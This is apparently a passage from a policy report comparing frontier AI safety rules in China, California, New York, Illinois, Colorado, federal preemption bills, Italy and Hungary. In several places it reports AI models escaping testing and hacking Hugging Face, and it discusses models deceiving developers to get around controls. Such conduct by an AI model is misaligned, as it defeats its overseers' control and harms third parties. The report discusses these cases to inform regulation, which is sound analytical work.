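Local offices mostly check what an AI system writes or shows. The question is whether they also check for dangers such as a model that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

In its 2024 technical document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological and chemical weapons. But it set no test for these risks, and its list of 31 risks includes none of them, so a company can pass the filing without providing any evidence about them.

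In July 2026 Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, identified this as his first known mention of the risk for AI specifically. Contributors doubted that his speech or other policy signals showed concern about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. "Controllable" has long been a standard word in Chinese AI policy, and it can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

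In September the CAC itself drew attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology, and TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered both in briefs dated September 10 and 23. The framework is non-binding guidance, so local offices cannot penalise anyone for ignoring it.

The binding texts have changed much less. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the new AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law adds no legal requirements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered that risk unlikely in the near term. None of the targets that Xinhua listed for the 2026 drive concerns either risk. The closest thing in its report is a measure taken by a company, the AI developer MiniMax, which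 blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software.

After visiting the Shanghai conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar judgement in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. They describe regulators who focus on information security and content, and AI companies that treat safety as a matter of compliance. Such companies will do what the filing test requires but have little reason to go further.

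One new binding rule could cover dangerous research before release. On April 2, 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other institutions issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they start. The draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped this exception. Certain high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. The weakness is that the first reviewers work for the organisation they review, unless it hires an outside service centre. Standards for the reviews were still being planned in April.

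In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that, in its own tests of advanced models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One would expect this pattern if regulators tested only for forbidden answers. But the tests also cover models from outside China, so Chinese enforcement cannot be the whole explanation.

TC260 now has plans that could create duties to address some of these risks. In April its working group listed the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, among its priorities for 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). A TC260 report on agents proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. The report mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised actions and failures that spread between systems, but it also suggests limiting how independently agents may act.

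If the CAC added a test for biological misuse to the filing, every provincial office would have to apply it to new AI services offered to the public, without waiting for a new law or authority. The test would not cover models that companies use only internally, and it would cover services that have already completed filing only if the CAC ordered a second check. An office that receives one filing every two months would also have trouble finding someone qualified to judge the answers.

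## How frontier AI safety laws spread between US states

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI developers, so US states have taken their rules from one another. By early December 2026, California, New York and Illinois each had a frontier AI safety law. All three draw partly on a California bill that never took effect.

### A vetoed bill and its successor

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down completely and hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and asked a group of experts for recommendations.

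The group's final report, published in June 2025, strongly emphasized transparency and reporting, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. In July, Wiener expanded another of his bills, SB 53, to follow the report. Staff of a California State Assembly committee described the expanded bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". That version still required outside audits from 2030 and let the attorney general update by regulation which companies the law covered, but the legislature removed both provisions before the final vote. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to technology industry lobbying.

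Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after his veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he presented the law as a blueprint for other states.

The law has two size thresholds, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one whose whole corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

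Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they test for catastrophic risk, respond to the results and protect unreleased models from theft. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

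SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, but it sets no test that a model must pass and no result at which a company must stop a release. Commitments that used to be voluntary are now enforceable, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks that are hard to violate. Companies can also weaken a framework later if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

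The attorney general can sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but does not risk this fine.

### New York's rewrite

In June 2025, before California had passed SB 53, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which borrowed some of SB 1047's central ideas. Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, 2025. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval depended on amendments to bring the act closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

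The amendments replaced the act's entire content, as a comparison of New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) with the final text from the New York State Senate (2026) shows:

| Subject | RAISE Act as first passed | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; developers must follow their own frameworks |
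| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if computing cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summaries |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
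| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The most important change is the removal of the deployment ban, the only duty that could have kept a dangerous model off the market even if its developer's framework allowed its release. The switch from a spending threshold to a revenue threshold also exempts well-funded start-ups that train very large models but do not yet sell much.

New York still went further than California. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share its costs. The office can write rules and add reporting requirements without a new act of the legislature. However, the New York act lacks whistleblower protections like those in California's SB 53.

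### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois legislators at first copied California closely. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, an Illinois bill that did not become law, had the same title as the California act and copied CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, as "ILCompute". A February 2026 bill with a different title still included ILCompute, and its synopsis did not mention audits.

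Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law dropped the computing cluster and became the first in any US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

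Auditors check whether a company has complied with the act's transparency and framework duties. They can establish that it ran the tests it promised, but a company with a weak framework can still pass.

Illinois also restored whistleblower protection, though without some of the remedies in SB 53. In California, an employee who shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal wins unless the company proves by clear and convincing evidence that it had independent reasons. The Illinois act has no such rule, although the state's general whistleblower law still applies.

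| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Model above 10^26 operations, revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
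| Registration | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 19, 2025; amendments March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
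| Lag from first signature | 94 days | 378 days | 179 days; 544 for frameworks and audits |

All three laws also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### One definition, three states

Copying California's definition of a critical safety incident also spread a gap in it. In August 2026 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI's models had escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, and Wiener thought choosing a narrower law had been a mistake.

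A hack like this can fall outside the law because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a hack that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion does not qualify under them. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, counts only if the behaviour demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

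New York's original definition was broader. It covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and the critical failure of technical controls, if either gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A model that breaks out of a test and attacks another company would very probably have qualified. The amendments replaced this definition with California's, which Illinois also copied. From January 2027, companies will have four offices in three states to report to, but under the shared definition they may not have to report an incident like the one at Hugging Face to any of them.

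The incident also changed what politicians and companies asked for. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a New York proposal for audits by state-licensed auditors and possible limits on computing power. By early December, California's attorney general and a state senator had introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

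### Why one state copies another

In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Shipan and Volden distinguished four ways a policy can spread: learning, economic competition, imitation and coercion. They found evidence for all four in the antismoking rules of the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000. Several of these mechanisms make a government more likely to adopt what its neighbours have adopted, so similar laws in three states do not show which mechanism was involved.

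Learning here means adopting a policy because it has worked elsewhere. New York and Illinois could hardly have known whether SB 53 worked. Hochul signed the RAISE Act 13 days before California's law took effect and signed the amendments less than three months after it did. Illinois had six months of experience to study, but California's first summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027. Politicians did learn what a governor would sign, Wiener from the veto of SB 1047 and New York's legislators from Hochul's conditions.

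In Shipan and Volden's account, competition leads a government to avoid a rule that would drive business to its neighbours, but to copy a rule when uniformity benefits everyone. The state laws fit both effects. Companies gain from a New York law that accepts the documents they already write for California. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, passed the law with the longest reporting deadline and the lowest penalties for repeat violations. Illinois had much less of this industry to lose and added audits. The same interest in local industry shapes how Chinese provinces apply national AI plans. However, three states are too few to separate its effect from that of timing, because Illinois also wrote its law last and could build on the other two.

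Imitation means copying a government's policy in order to resemble that government, whatever the policy's results. The state laws contain plenty of copied text. For example, California's law begins by saying the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and New York's amended act has the same sentence with "New York" in place of "California". But identical wording also lowers costs for companies, so it can be evidence of either competition or imitation. ILCompute, a public computing cluster in Illinois, is better evidence of imitation because it would not make it easier for companies to comply.

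States have little power to coerce one another, which Shipan and Volden attribute partly to the US Constitution's commerce clause. The federal government can coerce states, but federal officials have so far used their pressure to discourage state AI laws.

The four channels leave out the advocacy groups that bring draft bills to legislators. Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. A group that works in several states can offer each the same text, and the result would look like imitation even if the legislators had never looked at other states' bills.

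### How one state's law reaches the whole country

A developer normally trains one model and sells it everywhere. Making a separate version for California would not help it avoid SB 53, because the duties depend on how the company trained its model and how much it earns, not on how many Californians use it. New York's act covers only frontier models that operate at least partly in the state, but in practice that includes every major chatbot. A company could avoid the act only by leaving one of the largest markets in the country.

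Publication has the widest reach, because when a company posts its framework online to satisfy California, people in Texas and Germany can read it too. California's choices in carrying out the law therefore affect the rest of the United States and other countries, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues.

Companies' actions since SB 53 support this, with one large reservation. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025, shortly before it took effect, and did not limit it to Californian users. Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for the Illinois law to start with the documents they wrote for California or New York, which suggests one set of documents can serve all three states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have created a national standard in practice.

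According to the findings of SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so most of the documents might exist without the law. Its effect would be easier to see in companies that had published little before, and in what companies can no longer do, such as quietly drop a framework when it becomes inconvenient.

Incident reports, by contrast, go only to officials of the state that requires them and are exempt from public records laws, so a regulator in Ohio can learn from a report filed in California only if California shares it. California's SB 53 allows officials to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". New York's wording is broader and allows its office to send them to other governmental entities in general. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without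 New Legislation*, proposes that states use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

### Enforcement so far

California appears not to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the law's duties began. Its most visible action is an investigation of OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September.

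The case could continue despite the gap in the incident definition. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, and penalises a company for breaking that framework. Prosecutors could ask whether OpenAI followed its own rules during the test, though the answer would depend on how precisely those rules were written. The investigation may also be based on other California laws.

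Unlike most EU member states, New York has prepared to enforce its law before developers' duties begin. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the financial services department opened registration for large developers and Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act. Developers must register by January 1, 2027. The companies supervised by the department's oversight office pay its running costs, so it should depend less on the state budget than a European authority does. But the penalty for not registering is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid share of those costs.

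### Patchwork or common standard

Lawyers disagree about whether the statutes form a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized". Another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), treats New York's law as "another unique state standard" because of its 72-hour deadline and other differences from California's.

Critics of state laws worry less about three similar acts than about the requirements that could follow. Each new state may add a deadline, a form or a definition, and New York's office can add requirements by regulation. Companies that sell one product nationally will tend to follow the strictest rule, so one state's legislature can decide how developers serve people in the other 49. Congress, where every voter is represented, could set a single rule.

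Supporters answer that Congress has had the chance to act and has not. The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker, at the signing of SB 315, said many in Washington were captive to interests that profit from having no regulation. States can also test ideas before the whole country adopts them. Illinois's audit idea is already being considered elsewhere. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that a draft federal bill includes audits by licensed organisations and that Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. The argument about testing is weaker when states copy one another word for word, since three identical definitions test only one idea.

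There seem to be no reliable figures for what the three laws cost companies, but the statutes give a rough idea of the work involved. In 2028 a large developer will be able to use one framework and one report per model in all three states. It will send each state its summaries of internal risks, usually 12 filings a year with much the same content. It will also keep two registrations up to date and pay a share of two offices' costs. None of this looks heavy for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. The Illinois audit could cost considerably more, but only one state requires it, so that cost does not come from inconsistency between the laws. Smaller frontier developers avoid most of these duties.

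OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 is also weak evidence that the law's burden is bearable. It is weak because OpenAI had just suffered a public embarrassment, and because a large company can gain from rules that its smaller rivals find harder to meet.

The statutes partly address the differences between state rules by letting each state accept a federal standard for incident reporting in place of its own, provided the federal standard is at least equivalent. Illinois also requires the federal standard to include independent audits. The standard can come from a federal guidance document as well as a federal law. A company that chose to follow the guidance and then failed to meet it would violate state law, so non-binding federal guidance could become legally enforceable in California, New York or Illinois.

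## When one level of government works against another

California, New York and Illinois agreed to accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, assuming that Washington might write one. Since 2025, however, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress have often put more effort into stopping state AI laws than into replacing them. They have tried legislation, lawsuits and conditions on federal money. In the EU and China, conflicts arise instead when national governments or cities depart from a higher government's rules.

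### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, 2025, the US House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the ban covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce, but not state laws with criminal penalties. It would have preempted state laws without offering federal safety rules in exchange.

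Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Such a bill may contain only budget measures, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which had recently passed a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with its supporters, then abandoned the deal. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to delete the ban.

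Opposition to preemption was weaker than the margin of the Senate vote suggests. Even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. Supporters tried again later that year but failed to add preemption to the annual defence bill.

### Executive Order 14365

President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which the government published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It gave federal officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

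| Tool | Instruction to federal officials | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws | A judge must find that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law |
| List of state laws | The Commerce Department identifies "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days | The list does not change any state law |
| Broadband grants | The department withholds some remaining money from states with such laws | Only as far as federal law allows |
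| Other grants | Agencies consider requiring states to promise not to enforce such laws during the grant period | Congress must have given the agency room to set such a condition |
| Agency rules | The communications and trade regulators look for ways to override state laws | An agency can do so only with powers that Congress gave it |

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because the US Constitution places itself, federal laws and treaties above state law, but not executive orders. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it can affect a state law only through a power that the president or an agency already has. Congress has passed no general AI law that would grant such a power.

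Two Supreme Court cases about pigs show how much the survival of a state law can depend on Congress. In 2012, in *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the court struck down a California rule on slaughterhouses that included a ban on selling meat from pigs unable to walk. Congress had barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate, and the court decided that the sales ban amounted to one. In 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs raised in cramped conditions. Most of the pork came from other states, but the producers could not point to a federal law that displaced the ban, so they relied on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits state interference with trade between states. State AI laws are currently in a position more like that of the ban upheld in 2023.

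Conditional grants avoid this problem because a state can keep its law but stop enforcing it in return for the money. Courts expect grant conditions to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the grant, so a condition about AI is easier to defend on a grant for AI research than on one for rural broadband.

### Colorado's first law

Colorado became the test case with its 2024 act, SB 24-205, which applied to AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending and housing. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included both deliberate unequal treatment and unlawful unequal effects on protected groups.

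| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs SB 24-205, with a start date of February 1, 2026 |
| August 28, 2025 | After a special session, Polis signs a bill moving the start to June 30, 2026 |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 criticises the Colorado law |
| April 9, 2026 | xAI sues in federal court |
| Late April 2026 | The US Justice Department joins the case on xAI's side |
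| April 27, 2026 | A magistrate judge approves a pause in enforcement |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs the replacement, SB 26-189, with a start date of January 1, 2027 |

According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated freedom of speech, the dormant Commerce Clause, due process and equal protection. It said developers would have to rebuild their models to produce answers that matched the state's views. The law firm describes the Justice Department's intervention as the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under the December order.

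One weakness of the speech argument was that the act mainly covered decisions such as who gets a loan, and governments have long restricted discrimination in lending. The act largely exempted chatbots that only answer questions, if their terms of use forbade discriminatory content. The equal protection argument had a clearer basis in the act's text, because its definition of discrimination excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The government could argue that the state was forbidding some unequal treatment and permitting other kinds. The 2023 pork ruling made the Commerce Clause argument harder to win.

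### A pause that both sides requested

No judge ruled on any of these arguments. U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) is a procedural order on a joint motion, although LawFuel called it an injunction. The parties asked the court to cancel a scheduling conference, suspend deadlines and accept their agreement to pause enforcement temporarily. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung applied the factors from *String Cheese Incident*, a 2006 case about when to put litigation on hold. These concern burdens on the parties, the court's convenience and the interests of the public and others outside the case. Before granting a preliminary injunction, by contrast, a judge has to consider whether the challenger is likely to win.

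xAI had not yet filed its motion for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the pause protected companies from investigations and penalties for any violation up to 14 days after a ruling on that motion. The protection was broader than a delay, since the state could not go back later and punish what companies had done in the meantime.

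Law360 (2026) links Attorney General Philip Weiser's agreement not to enforce the act to unfinished rulemaking and a possible replacement. About nine weeks before the act was due to start, companies still did not have the complete rules. Weiser therefore gave up little by pausing enforcement. The pause also set no precedent, so California and New York cannot learn from the case whether a court would uphold their laws, and the Justice Department cannot cite it as a constitutional victory.

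### What the replacement removed

SB 26-189 drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments, ArentFox Schiff reported. The assessments were more specific than the duty. A company using a hiring tool would have had to describe the tool's purpose, data, performance and known limitations, and analyse whether it might discriminate. The company would have had to repeat this every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the tool.

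This loss matters because individuals can rarely see discrimination by a statistical system. A rejected applicant knows about only one decision, and the company holds the results for the hundreds or thousands of applicants needed to reveal a pattern. The old law required the company to look for that pattern before anyone complained.

### How much did the lawsuit cause?

Polis and Weiser, both Democrats, had doubts about the 2024 act long before xAI sued. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that both worried about a "state-by-state patchwork" of rules. The legislature had postponed the act more than three months before Trump's order and more than seven months before the lawsuit. In March 2026 a working group convened by Polis proposed a narrower replacement. Opposition within Colorado was therefore already pushing the state to weaken the law, and it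 would probably have done so without federal action.

The lawsuit may still have affected the timing. In 2025, with the start date approaching, legislators managed only to postpone it. In 2026, according to Jenner & Block, they still agreed only on a later date when the Justice Department joined the case. They passed the replacement within weeks. The pause in enforcement had weakened opponents' main reason to compromise, because supporters of the old act could no longer count on it taking effect on June 30 if the talks failed. The end of the legislative session in May also put pressure on legislators, so the lawsuit's separate effect is impossible to measure, but it most likely helped produce a replacement rather than a second postponement.

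### Three years of preemption

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, the draft offered federal duties in return for displacing state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists duties to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo audits by federally licensed organisations, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

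The dispute over the draft was about which state laws it would displace. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, but not general laws or laws about the use of AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expected courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court had done with the 2012 slaughterhouse rule. If a company could comply with a state law only by changing how it trained its model, a court would probably treat that law as regulating development.

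On this reading, the draft would have displaced much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock thought it would almost certainly cover Colorado's replacement law, California's AB 2013 on training data and a Texas law that bans developing AI for sexual images of children. It was less clear whether it would cover state laws on children's use of chatbots, because companies might be able to comply with them only through model training. He was more worried about future laws, since the draft would have stopped states from responding to new dangers from 2027 through 2029.

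Bullock also gives a good argument for federal rules. Under California's SB 53, he writes, xAI complies by publishing a short, general safety framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The Commerce Department could write minimum standards for both frameworks and auditors. It is less certain that it would, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

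Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after the draft. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) limits preemption to certain subjects:

| Subject | Moratorium (2025) | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Most regulation of AI systems | Rules specifically about developing AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports |
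| State rules spared | Criminal laws, among others | General laws and laws on use or deployment | These, plus laws protecting minors and rules for the states' own use of AI |
| Time limit | Ten years | Three years | None in the preemption clause |
| Federal duties in exchange | None | Frameworks, incident reports, audits | The same, plus emergency orders |

The narrower scope would leave most state AI laws in place but still affect the main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers, so a court would have to decide whether a duty that has applied in California since January 2026 counts as new. The word "enforcing" suggests that the ban would cover existing laws too.

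In some respects the federal bill is stricter than the state laws it would displace. The Commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state's frontier law gives officials. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it based on a new finding.

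The bill would also cover the kind of incident that SB 53 missed. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is killed or injured, so an escape like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack would probably qualify. The main duties would also reach some companies too small for the state laws. They would apply to developers with revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years, while the state laws require revenue above $500 million in one year.

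But regulation could only narrow the bill's coverage. An official at the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

The bill's timing is another weakness. Large developers would not have to publish a federal framework or hire an auditor until at least a year after enactment. If preemption began immediately, California's duties could lapse a year before the federal ones started. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute raised this problem in *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions to the bill, and asked that state laws stay in force until their replacements were ready. Although Rep. Lori Trahan's office assembled the collection to show support, several groups in it wanted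 changes.

### Congress after the November elections

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, but in early September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on it beyond referral to two committees. Eleven House AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

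Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, as Smith notes. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The new majority will probably demand more in exchange for preemption, since the House Democrats' AI commission has already called the June draft inadequate. Trump can veto a bill that he thinks displaces too little state law, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber. Until the two sides agree, the state laws will stay in force unless a court blocks them.

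### What Italy could add to the AI Act

In the EU, a counter-rule usually comes from a member state. As an EU regulation, the AI Act takes priority over national law, so member states may not add their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI systems in the areas it harmonises, unless the Act allows them to. The Act allows stricter national rules in a few areas, including remote biometric identification and the protection of workers whose employers use AI. Member states also keep their powers in fields the Act does not regulate, such as most criminal law.

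Italy passed the first broad national AI law in the EU. Law 132 of September 23, 2025, took effect on October 10. It did several things that the AI Act had left to national governments or had not covered:

- Publishing harmful AI-generated or altered images, videos or voices of a person without consent became a crime, with one to five years in prison.
- Lawyers and other professionals may use AI only to support their own work and must tell clients about it.
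- Judges must make decisions about facts, evidence and the interpretation of law themselves.
- Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI services.
- The national cybersecurity agency and the agency for digital government became Italy's AI authorities.

Italy's AI law avoids an open conflict with the EU's AI Act by stating that it creates no obligations beyond the Act for AI systems and general-purpose models. Most of its additions concern people, such as lawyers, judges and makers of deepfakes, and do not change the technical requirements for system providers. Legislators also dropped an earlier plan to require AI systems for public use to run on servers in Italy, which would have been much harder to reconcile with the EU's single market.

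The boundary is still uncertain in places. A lawyer who uses an AI system is also a "deployer" under the Act, so Italy's duty to tell clients about that use could look like an extra obligation on deployers. Italy can argue that it is regulating the legal profession. If a dispute reached an Italian court, the judge could ask the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the Act and would have to set aside any part of the Italian law that conflicted with it. A lawyer with a case can therefore challenge a national rule that may conflict with the Act without waiting for the Commission to sue.

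### Facial recognition at a banned march

Hungary went much further in March 2025, when its parliament banned assemblies that violate a 2021 law restricting the portrayal of homosexuality to minors. The main target was Budapest Pride. The same legislation let police use facial recognition to identify participants in banned assemblies, who faced fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500).

Six weeks earlier, the AI Act's ban on certain uses of "real-time" facial recognition had started to apply. Police may not identify people remotely in public places as events happen, except to search for certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Attending a banned march is a minor offence, so it fits none of these exceptions.

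Hungary's best defence was that the police could take pictures at the march and identify people later. The Act classifies later identification as a high-risk use rather than banning it, and will require approval by a judge or an independent authority and a link to a specific criminal offence or investigation. These requirements had not taken effect in 2025, and the EU's postponement of the high-risk rules delayed them until December 2027. Later identification therefore remains subject mainly to EU data protection law for the police, which allows the use of biometric data only when strictly necessary.

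The definition of "real-time" also covers short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify a maximum delay. Comparing a face with a database during the march would almost certainly violate the ban, while doing so three weeks later almost certainly would not. A court would have to decide the cases in between.

Enforcement was even weaker than the text, because on the day of the march, June 28, 2025, no national authority could yet use the Act's enforcement powers. Even if those powers had been available, a Hungarian authority would have had to use them against the Hungarian police. The Act also lets each member state decide whether its public bodies can be fined at all. A participant fined on the basis of a face match could have challenged the fine in court, but only after the police had identified them.

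The conflict was partly between the national government and the capital. Police banned the march, and Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event that needed no police permission. More than 100,000 people took part. In July the police announced they would not fine participants, so no one could challenge the face-matching rules in court over a fine from that march. In January 2026 prosecutors charged Karácsony over the event.

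The outcome is weak evidence that the AI Act restrained Hungary. Fining a crowd of that size would have been politically damaging and a lot of work, whatever EU law required. The Commission said it was examining the Hungarian rules, but it appears not to have opened a case under the AI Act. Smaller events are a harder test of the Act because police can identify and fine a few hundred people with much less effort. The threat of being recognised by cameras can also keep people away even if no one is fined.

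### Exceptions that Beijing allows

Chinese cities write exceptions to national AI rules under powers given to them by the central government, which can cancel those exceptions. They do not pass laws to block the national rules.

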